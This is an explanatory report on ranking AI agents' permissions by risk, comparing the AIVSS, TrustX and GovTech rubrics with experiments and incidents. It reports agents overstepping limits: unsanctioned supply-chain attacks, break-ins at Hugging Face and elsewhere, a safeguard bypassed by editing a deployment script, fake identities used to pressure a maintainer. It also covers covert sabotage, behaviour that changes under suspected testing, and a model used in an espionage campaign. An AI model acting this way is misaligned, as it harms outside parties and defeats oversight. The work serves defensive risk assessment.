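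Poisoning training data might require less access than it seems. In October 2025, AISI reported that its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. An agent that can write a small part of a dataset may therefore deserve the same scrutiny as one that can edit all of it.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to a fictional but typical AI developer that uses coding agents internally. In its analysis, loss of control begins when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The risk is especially high when the system can write to the developer's code and infrastructure, and perhaps to the pipelines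 that train and evaluate it. It can also build up gradually, without one dramatic failure.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that AI developers' public documents describe the sandboxes and lists of permitted commands that restrict agents, but don't identify who writes the rules these controls enforce. The documents name someone who may expand a deployment but no one who may reduce it. Developers may well have filled these roles without saying so. A company that has ranked its agent's affordances should still check that a particular person can withdraw them, because otherwise the ranking may never lead to a restriction.

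There is limited evidence that current models would sabotage their work on their own initiative. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, AISI saw no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview in its test environment. When AISI started the model partway through a task in which earlier steps had already moved towards sabotage, the model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, mostly covertly.

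This result is a reason to take the risk from persistent memory seriously. Researchers wrote the earlier steps in the test, but an agent's own notes could also lead a later session to resume harmful work. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* predicts that the risk will grow as companies give agents more ways to retain information during deployment. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has shown a deployed agent sabotaging its operator over several sessions in this way.

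*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The operations agent's most dangerous permission is deploying without sign-off, which could lead to an outage or to a subtly faulty fix that corrupts customers' data for weeks. Requiring a second person to approve deployments would help with both, though that person would be more likely to catch an obvious mistake than a fault that looks like reasonable code.

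### Misuse

In misuse, the attacker is the agent's own user. Barring untrusted input doesn't help, because the harmful instructions arrive through the channel the agent is supposed to obey. Human approval doesn't help either if the attacker gives it.

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive tests. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

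| Step | What the human operators did | Main affordances that Claude used |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Chose it | None |
| Surveying the target's systems | Very little | Internet access, including a browser |
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | Approved the break-in | Code execution and internet access |
| Moving through the network | Approved the use of stolen credentials | Code execution and the stolen credentials |
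| Collecting data | Approved what to take | Stolen credentials, code execution and an outbound connection |
| Recording progress | Very little | Files that lasted between sessions |

None of these affordances is unusual. The group relied mostly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and connected them to Claude through MCP servers that could run commands on other machines. The code it wrote mainly joined existing tools. The operations agent also has a shell and web access, the two affordances that mattered most, although its environment may not contain the same tools.

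Claude also didn't need credentials for the targets at the start, because it collected them after breaking in. Credentials therefore count as helpful rather than necessary for this harm, even though they played a large part in the campaign. A company can't prevent this kind of attack on others by withholding passwords from its agent if the agent still has a shell and an open connection.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. Extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the human five to twenty minutes. The human operators approved every major escalation, but they wanted the attack to succeed, so their approval did not protect anyone. Approval reduces misuse only when it comes from someone other than the user who made the request.

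The estimates come only from Anthropic, which could see what happened in Claude but not everything the attackers did elsewhere. Claude also made the campaign harder by claiming to have credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. That was in 2025, and newer models may need less checking.

The attackers supplied their own machines and tools, so no ranking of affordances would have helped Anthropic restrict that equipment. Anthropic could only cut off access to its model, which it did by banning accounts as it identified them over ten days. If the group had run an openly published model on its own hardware, the bans would have had no effect.

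A company has more control over the misuse of an agent that it runs itself. The added risk then depends on what the agent can reach that the user could not reach without it. Suppose a support clerk and a senior engineer can both give the operations agent tasks. The engineer can already deploy to production, so the agent's deployment credentials add little except speed to what the engineer could do maliciously. The clerk has no right to deploy but can change the live service through the agent.

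The company can close most of this gap by running each task with the permissions of the person who asked for it. The clerk could then have the agent investigate a fault, but an engineer would have to request the deployment. This is somewhat less convenient, and it doesn't protect against an engineer who turns against the company.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts discussing the Palisade experiment were more worried about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about models acting on their own. That seems a reasonable priority for most companies in the near term. A criminal supplies the motive and can supply money and computers, which removes several obstacles an agent acting alone would face.

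### The harms compared

The table classifies the seven affordances as required, helpful or irrelevant. Here, self-copying means that the agent copies its own model to a machine outside the operator's control, and misuse means a break-in at another organisation. Other kinds of misuse may need far fewer affordances. Lynch and colleagues also describe simulated agents that helped users to commit fraud, and an agent can write a false invoice without access to a shell.

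The table does not account for prompt injection, which would make internet access helpful for sabotage too. Access to model weights means permission to read them, so it is irrelevant to sabotage. It is helpful for misuse because a user with the weights can remove the model's refusals.

The entries are judgments, and no one has the data to turn them into probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical modelling of loss of control partly because there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Counting the "required" entries would also rank the affordances poorly, because credentials and self-modification help with all of these harms but are not strictly required for any of them. In a particular agent, they may be the only source of the access listed in the last row.

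| Affordance | Self-copying | Destructive sabotage | Subtle corruption | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution | Required | Helpful | Helpful | Required |
| Internet access | Required | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Required |
| Credentials | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Persistent memory | Helpful | Irrelevant | Helpful | Helpful |
| Spending authority | Helpful | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful |
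| Self-modification | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful |
| Model weights | Required | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Helpful |
| **What every route also needs** | A machine with enough computing power | Write access to something hard to restore | People or programs that rely on the output | A target that the agent can reach |

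## Scoring affordances with published risk rubrics

Sorting affordances into required, helpful and irrelevant doesn't produce a single ranking. A company that wants one may use a published rubric, which converts answers about an agent into a score or tier. Three rubrics from the past year combine those answers differently. AIVSS, from the security organisation OWASP, adds them up, the TrustX framework takes the highest, and the framework by Khoo and colleagues at GovTech uses them to select controls.

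All three rubrics were built to assess vulnerabilities or whole agents, so ranking affordances goes beyond their intended use. A simple test is to restrict the operations agent in one way and check whether the result changes by a sensible amount.

### AIVSS: adding ten factors

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The current version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

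An AIVSS score starts from one vulnerability, such as a way to plant instructions in a support ticket. The assessor rates its severity from 0 to 10 using version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for ordinary software flaws. AIVSS then adds an uplift for the agent's properties:

uplift = (10 − base severity) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base severity + uplift) × mitigation factor.

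The factor sum adds ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default, partly because attacks on agents are often plain text that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

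Suppose the flaw in the operations agent has a base severity of 7.0, a threat multiplier of 0.97, and no mitigation. The ratings below follow the rubric, with guesses where the agent's specification lacks details.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It deploys to production without sign-off |
| Tools | 1 | It has a shell and cloud credentials |
| Natural language | 1 | Written requests lead directly to commands |
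| Persistence | 1 | It keeps notes between sessions |
| Self-modification | 1 | It can edit its configuration, and write and run code |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts on a fairly narrow set of signals |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its actions vary within limits (a guess) |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Its logs are incomplete (a guess) |
| Identity | 0.5 | It uses separate credentials for some tools (a guess) |
| Multi-agent | 0 | It works alone |

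The factors add up to 7.0, so the uplift is 3 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.04 and the score is 9.0, the lowest in the "Critical" band.

If the agent had no memory, persistence would be 0 and the score would fall to 8.7, in the "High" band. Requiring a person to approve every action would set autonomy to 0 and give the same score, because every factor has the same weight. But the two restrictions would differ greatly in preventing an outage caused by a malicious ticket, since a reviewer might stop the bad deployment and removing the agent's memory probably wouldn't.

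Most restrictions that a company would actually consider change the ratings by less than a full point.

| Restriction | Change in the ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the notes | Persistence falls to 0.5, because the agent still remembers things within a session | 8.9 |
| Require sign-off for production deployments | Autonomy falls to 0.5 | 8.9 |
| Remove the shell | Self-modification falls to 0.5, unless the assessor counts deployment as running code | 8.9 or 9.0 |
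| Block edits to the configuration | None, because the agent can still write and run code | 9.0 |
| Remove web reading | None | 9.0 |
| Remove the spending allowance | None | 9.0 |

The configuration row is the most worrying, because blocking those edits protects the company's other restrictions but doesn't lower the score. Spending and access to model weights have no factor of their own. A developer could let this agent read unpublished weights without changing the factor sum, because the tools rating is already at its maximum.

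The base severity can capture some of the missing information. CVSS 4.0 counts damage to other systems, and OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent could reach. An assessor who removed the deployment credentials should therefore recalculate the base too, and much of the reduction in the score might come from that change. The table keeps the base at 7.0, so it probably understates how much removing the credentials would lower the score.

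The base also determines how much each factor can matter. A full point on one factor adds 0.77 to the final score when the base is 2.1, 0.29 when it is 7.0, and 0.06 when it is 9.4. A flaw with a base of 9.4 would still be Critical if the company set all ten factors to zero. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP sensibly advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, since patching the flaw would achieve little. In one of its examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of an online assistant, and a flaw with a base of 2.1 scores 7.1.

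The mitigation factor can outweigh all of this. An assessor might record sign-off on deployments as lower autonomy, which gives a score of 8.9, or as a partial mitigation, which gives 7.5. The rubric doesn't clearly rule out either. Strong mitigation would reduce the score to 6.1, below the base severity that OWASP describes as a floor.

#### What the scores can rank

OWASP warns users not to read too much into the decimals in AIVSS scores. The scores are ordinal, so they rank findings without measuring the distance between them. The step from 5 to 6 may represent a much smaller increase in harm than the step from 9 to 10. Users should therefore not average scores, and should treat two scores in the same band, such as 9.4 and 9.7, as equivalent. Differences between bands are still meaningful.

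By that rule, the fall from 9.0 to 8.7 is meaningful, but whether a restriction changes the band depends on the flaw's base score. With a base of 7.5, the same restriction would reduce the score from 9.2 to 9.0, and both are Critical. The bands alone also give little basis for ranking. OWASP's ten worked examples have base severities in all four bands, from Low to Critical, but after the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High.

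The warning applies equally to the factor ratings that go into the score. Adding them assumes that two half ratings are as bad as one full rating, and that a full rating for opacity is as bad as a full rating for tools. OWASP offers no evidence for either assumption.

Adding up the factors also fails to capture how affordances interact. OWASP calls the factors force multipliers and gives the example of a database flaw of severity 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. This catastrophe couldn't happen without a way to send the data out, but lowering the tools factor from 1 to 0 would take only 0.19 off the score.

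A separate table in the same document, which the scoring formula doesn't use, may be more useful for ranking. It lists the factors that matter most for each of ten agent risks, including autonomy for six of them and persistence for two. A company worried about someone manipulating the agent's memory would look at persistence, context and opacity, while one worried about tool misuse would look at autonomy, tools and natural language.

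OWASP's team is also developing a companion method based on decision tables. *AIVSS Execution Power*, an unfinished draft from CERT/CC, a vulnerability research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, rates an agent's autonomy of action, tool use, self-modification and planning on three levels each. Its decision table gives the top result, "high leverage", whenever at least two of the four ratings are at the highest level.

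The operations agent is at the highest level on all four affordances, so the company would have to lower three of them to change the result. Requiring approval for every action would lower both autonomy and planning, but the agent would remain at the top until the company also restricted its tools or its ability to modify itself.

Memory enters at a later step, when CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* combines execution power with ratings for the agent's environment and predictability. Suppose an assessor gives the operations agent the highest environment rating, partly because of its notes, and the middle predictability rating, which puts it in the top category. If removing the notes lowered the environment rating by one level, the agent would drop a category, whereas only requiring approval for its actions would leave it in the top one. Memory now ranks above autonomy instead of tying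 with it, which seems wrong for an agent whose most dangerous permission is deploying without sign-off.

### TrustX: taking the maximum

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. They assign it to the top tier, Tier 3, if it scores 3 on any dimension or has the highest of the five autonomy levels that Feng and colleagues define. Agents in that tier get the strictest controls, such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps board approval.

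The operations agent might get these ratings.

| Rating | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| 3 | Autonomy, action authority, system reach, blast radius (how many people a failure could affect), persistence, reversibility, data sensitivity, data egress (ways for data to leave) |
| 2 | Decision scope, temporal coupling (how far one action sets off others), aggregation risk (harm from combining data) |
| 1 | Control authority over other agents |

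The ratings add up to 31, for an average of 2.58, and the agent is in Tier 3. Removing its notes lowers persistence to 2 and the average to 2.5, but the tier doesn't change because seven other dimensions are still at 3. Requiring sign-off, or stripping customer details from the tickets, doesn't change it either. The tier wouldn't drop until the company had lowered all eight dimensions, and then the last restriction would appear to have caused the entire drop.

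A single restriction therefore earns no credit, which is right for closing one of several outbound channels but wrong for removing private data.

Under the framework's published rules, an agent is low risk only if every dimension is 1, and a single 2 is enough to make it medium risk. The average, which the framework also calculates, therefore can't help to separate the two levels, although Liu and colleagues say it does. It could still help a company follow its progress within Tier 3, but it would give all twelve dimensions equal weight, which is also a weakness of AIVSS.

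A disagreement over one rating can change an agent's tier. Liu and colleagues illustrate the framework with seven types of agent, including one that makes purchases and payments. Under the rubric, full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, but they give this agent a 1 for action authority and put it in Tier 2. Following the rubric would move it to Tier 3. They present the scores as illustrations and name subjective scoring as a main limitation of the framework.

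Four of the seven types end up in Tier 3 and three in Tier 2. Even a coding tool that only suggests the next few lines is medium risk, because it remembers the session and may see confidential code. To reach Tier 1, an agent would need no memory and no access to internal data, among other conditions. The framework may therefore barely distinguish between agents at a company that has many of them.

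Several affordances have no dimension of their own, including code execution, self-modification, exposure to outsiders' text and access to model weights. A separate checklist for coding assistants covers prompt injection and leaked credentials. In the core framework, the corresponding checklist affects the recommended controls but not the tier.

### GovTech: mapping capabilities to controls

Khoo and colleagues don't calculate a score. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, published in December 2025, starts from thirteen capabilities, such as code execution, internet access, business transactions and system management. They prefer capabilities to individual tools because many search tools do the same thing, while one GitHub connection can do a dozen different things. An organisation applies the framework in five steps:

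1. The developer declares which capabilities the agent has.
2. A risk register, which is a reference list of known risks, shows what could go wrong with each capability. It also covers the agent's components, such as its memory, and its overall design.
3. The organisation rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and from 1 to 5 for likelihood.
4. It keeps the risks that reach its chosen thresholds on both scales.
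5. It applies the controls that the register lists for those risks, then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The controls have three levels. Level 0 controls are mandatory. The organisation should adopt Level 1 controls or adapt them to its needs. Level 2 controls are best practices for high-risk systems.

The choice of thresholds strongly affects how many risks the framework keeps. Khoo and colleagues apply it to two invented agents, a research agent with three capabilities and a coding agent with seven. The research agent has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and these 10 lead to 17 controls. The coding agent has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass thresholds of 3 for both. Part of the gap between 10 and 25 comes from the lower likelihood threshold, as Khoo and colleagues acknowledge, so the two counts don't show how much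 riskier the coding agent is.

According to Khoo and colleagues, the coding agent has twice as many risks from capabilities as the research agent. If the two agents share the same risks from components and design, the coding agent's extra 10 risks all come from capabilities, so the research agent has 10 risks from capabilities and 28 from everything else. Most of the applicable risks would then not depend on which capabilities a company grants.

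The table applies the method to five risks of the operations agent. The first row uses the paper's ratings for the research agent. The second row uses the paper's likelihood rating for the coding agent, but a higher impact rating because the operations agent works on the live service. The other ratings are invented.

| Risk | Capability | Impact | Likelihood | Kept at 3 and 3? | Kept at 3 and 4? |
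|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A web page redirects the agent | Internet access | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| The agent deletes the live database | File and data management | 5 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| A faulty fix corrupts customers' data for weeks | Code execution | 5 | 3 | Yes | No |
| The agent loosens its own permissions | System management | 4 | 3 | Yes | No |
| The agent wastes its $500 allowance | Business transactions | 2 | 4 | No | No |

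Raising the likelihood threshold from 3 to 4 removes the corrupted data from the list, although its impact is 5, the highest possible score. With separate thresholds, a rare disaster can fail the likelihood test even if its expected loss is higher than that of a common nuisance. A company that uses the framework should probably keep every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely.

The framework doesn't order the risks that remain. A company could multiply impact by likelihood, which gives 20 for each of the first two rows, 15 for the third and 12 for the fourth, but that would treat positions on a scale as quantities, a mistake OWASP warns against.

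The framework does order the controls, with mandatory ones first, but this isn't an order for removing affordances. For prompt injection through websites, the paper's example lists three controls: filters that look for attacks, cleaning of web text before it reaches the model, and search services that return structured results. None of these removes the agent's web access or limits where it can send data.

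The operations agent's affordances don't match the framework's entries one to one. Unlike AIVSS, the framework specifically covers spending, under business transactions. A shell falls under at least three capabilities: code execution, file management and system management. Notes fall under the memory component, not the capabilities, and model weights have no capability of their own. Khoo and colleagues say that risks from combined capabilities may remain after the controls are in place, so a company has to look for dangerous combinations itself.

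### The case for each method

On the TrustX rubric, an agent that handles regulated data could score 3 on that dimension and 1 on the other eleven, while another agent could score 2 on all twelve. Their totals are 14 and 24, so adding the scores makes the second agent look much riskier, but taking the maximum puts only the first in the top tier. The first agent can read records but can't change anything, and its outputs are tightly limited, so a leak is unlikely but could be serious and impossible to undo. Adding the scores counts the agent's other limits in its favour, while taking the maximum ignores them.

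Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. Critics might say that this holds back useful products, and the paper cites voice technology that the UK's National Health Service adopted despite its high-risk features. Liu and colleagues respond that flagging a serious risk early gives developers time to build safeguards. That is a good argument for using an agent's highest property score to decide whether it needs a careful review, but it doesn't help reviewers decide what to restrict.

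Adding allows partial progress to show up in the result, at least for affordances that have a factor. It can also draw attention to a flaw that looks trivial by itself. A security team using only CVSS would leave a flaw rated 2.1 near the bottom of its queue, while AIVSS moves it up if the agent has broad access. This makes AIVSS more useful for comparing flaws across several agents than for ranking one agent's affordances.

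The advantages of mapping to controls are mostly practical. A developer without security training can fill in a form listing what the agent does and get back a list of safeguards to build. The organisation can also add a new risk without recalculating every agent's score. But the safeguards depend heavily on which risks are in the register. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by research or real cases, which avoids a long list of speculative risks but could leave out a harm that nobody has studied yet.

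None of the three rubrics has weights or thresholds validated against outcomes. Validation would require scoring many agents, recording what went wrong, and checking whether higher scores went with more frequent or more severe harm. OWASP says it set the lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, by consensus as a "provisional anchor" and plans to calibrate it with data from users. Liu and colleagues present illustrative scores but do not test how well they predict harm or whether two assessors would give the same agent the same ratings.

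Khoo and colleagues support their list somewhat better, backing each risk in their draft register with a real example or an academic study. This is evidence that the risks exist, but not that the thresholds select the right risks or that the mandatory controls prevent the most harm. They leave validating both the risks and the controls to future work.

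## Checking a ranking against experiments and incidents

Without that kind of validation, a rubric's score can't confirm that a ranking is right. To check the ranking, a company has to compare what agents do with and without an affordance, either in experiments or in real incidents.

### The on-off experiment

An affordance's contribution to risk, R(S with *a*) − R(S without *a*), can be measured by experiment. Researchers would give one model the same task many times, with the same instructions and safeguards, and switch affordances on and off between runs. The contribution is the change in how often the harm occurs, multiplied by the size of the harm.

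Each of the seven affordances compared earlier (code execution, internet access, credentials, memory, spending authority, self-modification and model weights) can be on or off, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A smaller design starts with everything on and removes one affordance at a time. This takes only 8 configurations, but it misses substitutes, such as money and a cloud credential, either of which can provide computing power. Removing every pair as well takes 21 more configurations and would reveal any two affordances that can replace each other, but not groups of three.

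Researchers also need to run each configuration enough times to tell real differences from chance. Two models compared below had harm rates of 29.2% and 6.3%. Detecting a difference that large takes about 40 runs of each model by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a demanding simulated break-in cost $168.

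| Design | Configurations | Runs | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one affordance at a time | 8 | 320 | $54,000 |
| Remove one or two at a time | 29 | 1,160 | $195,000 |
| Test every combination | 128 | 5,120 | $860,000 |

An AI developer could afford any of these. But most harms that worry a company are much rarer, and distinguishing a rate of 1% from 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs per configuration. At the same price, even the smallest design would then cost over $6 million.

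Statisticians commonly save runs by testing only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. Sixteen combinations are enough to estimate the average effect of seven affordances, but those estimates can be wrong when a harm needs three affordances together, as data theft does.

The researchers would also have to check that an affordance they switched off stayed off. In AISI's simulated break-in, a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect. If a similar mistake happened in an on-off experiment, the researchers would attribute the results to the wrong set of affordances.

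Removing an affordance can also change how the agent uses the others. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on internet files it couldn't reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on a later incident, the agent spent a long time looking for a solution, then tried to break into an internal service, one of the few things it could reach. The lack of internet access made the task impossible and the agent's remaining access more dangerous. An experiment should therefore include tasks that the agent can finish in every configuration, so that the effect of removing an affordance can be separated from the effect of making a task impossible.

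### Studies that vary part of the list

*Progent* (2025) describes software that could serve as the switch in such an experiment. It checks each tool call and blocks any that its rules forbid. The developer can wrap it around an agent's tools or place it between the agent and the model, without changing the rest of the agent. A person can write the rules, or a language model can draft them for each request and update them as the agent works.

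Comparing an agent with and without Progent measures the effect of a whole policy. If attacks fall, the result doesn't show which forbidden tool was responsible. To rank affordances, researchers would have to change one rule at a time and prevent the rules from updating during each test. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's update mechanism may loosen restrictions when a tool returns text containing an attack. The same review notes that the guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's text output. An agent that misleads its user without calling a tool would therefore look the same with or without Progent.

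Goel's small experiment comes closer to measuring one affordance's contribution to risk. He compared an agent with and without ambient credentials, the secrets available in its environment, but tested only one agent and one kind of attack.

AISI's simulated break-in, called Zero Energy, tested what an agent can do without two of the affordances, internet access and login credentials. The models had a shell and a connection to a fictional company's network. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and AISI hadn't planted a route for them to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

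The two newer models, then, can take over a network of this kind without internet access or starting credentials. If the operations agent's shell runs on an ordinary server, the shell's connection to internal services may be enough for the agent to obtain credentials that nobody gave it. But the router mistake had put the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

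None of these studies varies all seven affordances. Zero Energy also has no matching runs with internet access, so it can show that an affordance wasn't necessary but not how much it would have added.

### The same access with different models

Researchers can also hold the affordances fixed and change the model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test of whether OpenAI models would leave the permitted targets and attack an outside software project. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. AISI gave the models simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

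The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and all took place in simulation.

Differences in access probably don't explain the gap, because the scenario determines what an agent can reach, whichever model is in use. In the published examples, agents get a shell on a simulated machine and a tool for submitting answers. The researchers also switched off the cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous cyber activity) for every model. The runs weren't identical, because another language model generated the replies to the agent's commands during each run. GPT-5.5 also ran on fewer scenarios, so its figure is less certain than the other two.

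An agent with no internet connection can't attack an outside software project, so if the researchers had removed the simulated connection and it had stayed off, the rate of attempted attacks would have been zero for every model. In these scenarios, internet access therefore contributed 29.2 percentage points to the chance of an attempted attack with Astra, 6.3 points with Sol and nothing with GPT-5.5. A company that replaced Sol with Astra would have to move internet access up its ranking for this harm, even if the agent's permissions stayed the same.

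In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later ran the evaluation on eight models. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why a model stopped before completing an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery of malicious code | Main reason for stopping, when it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
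| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters for ranking because an extra affordance can remove a practical obstacle. Mythos 5 sometimes gave up because it couldn't get an email address or open a GitHub account. An operator who gave it a working GitHub account would have solved that problem. GPT-5.5's zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, and credentials may add more risk to GPT-5.5 than its score suggests. This is only weak evidence, though, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect its real reasons.

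The models' suspicions about the experiment make the rates harder to interpret. Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for Sol, and Astra might behave better if it believed its targets were real. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, so their rates may be low partly because they thought they were being observed. The differences between models are large, but the exact contributions would probably change in ordinary use.

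Other tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in a simulation of 54,218 tasks. In one flagged case, Astra changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard on a live system. In another, it took a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages.

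These results may be compatible, because AISI chose hard challenges with an open connection and a history of failure, whereas OpenAI's simulation covered a much larger set of tasks. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, although it received fewer flags overall. Even if Astra is safer for most work, a company using it should probably rank stray credentials higher than it would with Sol.

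#### Instructions and approval

Souly and colleagues also tested a simpler restriction. They took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often and added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. A sentence that prevents most attacks is well worth adding, but an operator couldn't count on it, since 8% of the runs with it still ended in an attack.

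Mythos 5 was harder to stop with words. Järviniemi and colleagues gave it an edited summary of its earlier work and restarted it just before it submitted malicious code. Even when 16 edits indicated that the software project belonged to a real person unconnected with the test, it continued in every run they observed. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This supports the earlier decision to count a limit as a permission only if software enforces it.

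In the ten scenarios, Astra asked its operator for permission at least once in 82% of runs. Instead of a human reply, it received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as permission in 44% of runs. A person reading the requests could have refused many of these attacks, so the absence of a human probably added a good deal to the risk. A human reviewer would not have stopped every attack, because Astra also attacked without asking, and Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked.

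### What happened in the incidents

Real incidents show what agents did with access to live systems, but there is no matching case in which the agent lacked the affordance. Five incidents or groups of incidents cover most of the harms a company might want to check.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on cybersecurity tasks. The agents had shells in isolated environments and were supposed to get software packages from an internal service, so they wouldn't need a direct internet connection. Many used the same credential for that service.

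The agents found flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, had accidentally made public. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its production workers, the processes that handle datasets, and to download four private code repositories. They were looking for material that would help them pass the tests.

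Agents took administrative control of the service in late June. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the weak points it knew about and limited the requests that agents could make. Testing resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet through a different flaw in the same service.

The flaws were substitutes for each other, like two outbound channels, so a ranking should group them under one entry for the package service. OpenAI eventually removed that service from the environment.

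#### Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's later assessment covers four incidents, all in evaluations built by the same partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

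The affordances described in Claude's instructions did not include internet access, but the machine had it, so Claude didn't have to escape from anything to get online. An auditor who relied on the instructions would have marked internet access as absent and given it no contribution to risk.

#### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on a pair of simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

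In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that success or failure had sometimes depended on human vigilance.

With access held roughly constant, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of 44. The runs weren't independent, because later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Still, Mythos 5 and Sol rank in the same order as in the simulated results, so the difference between them is less likely to come from the simulation alone.

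#### The Medicare portal

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. The agent accessed public and non-public files. This brief account doesn't establish whether OpenAI had intended the agent to be able to reach the portal, or whether the agent used a credential.

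#### Production database deletions

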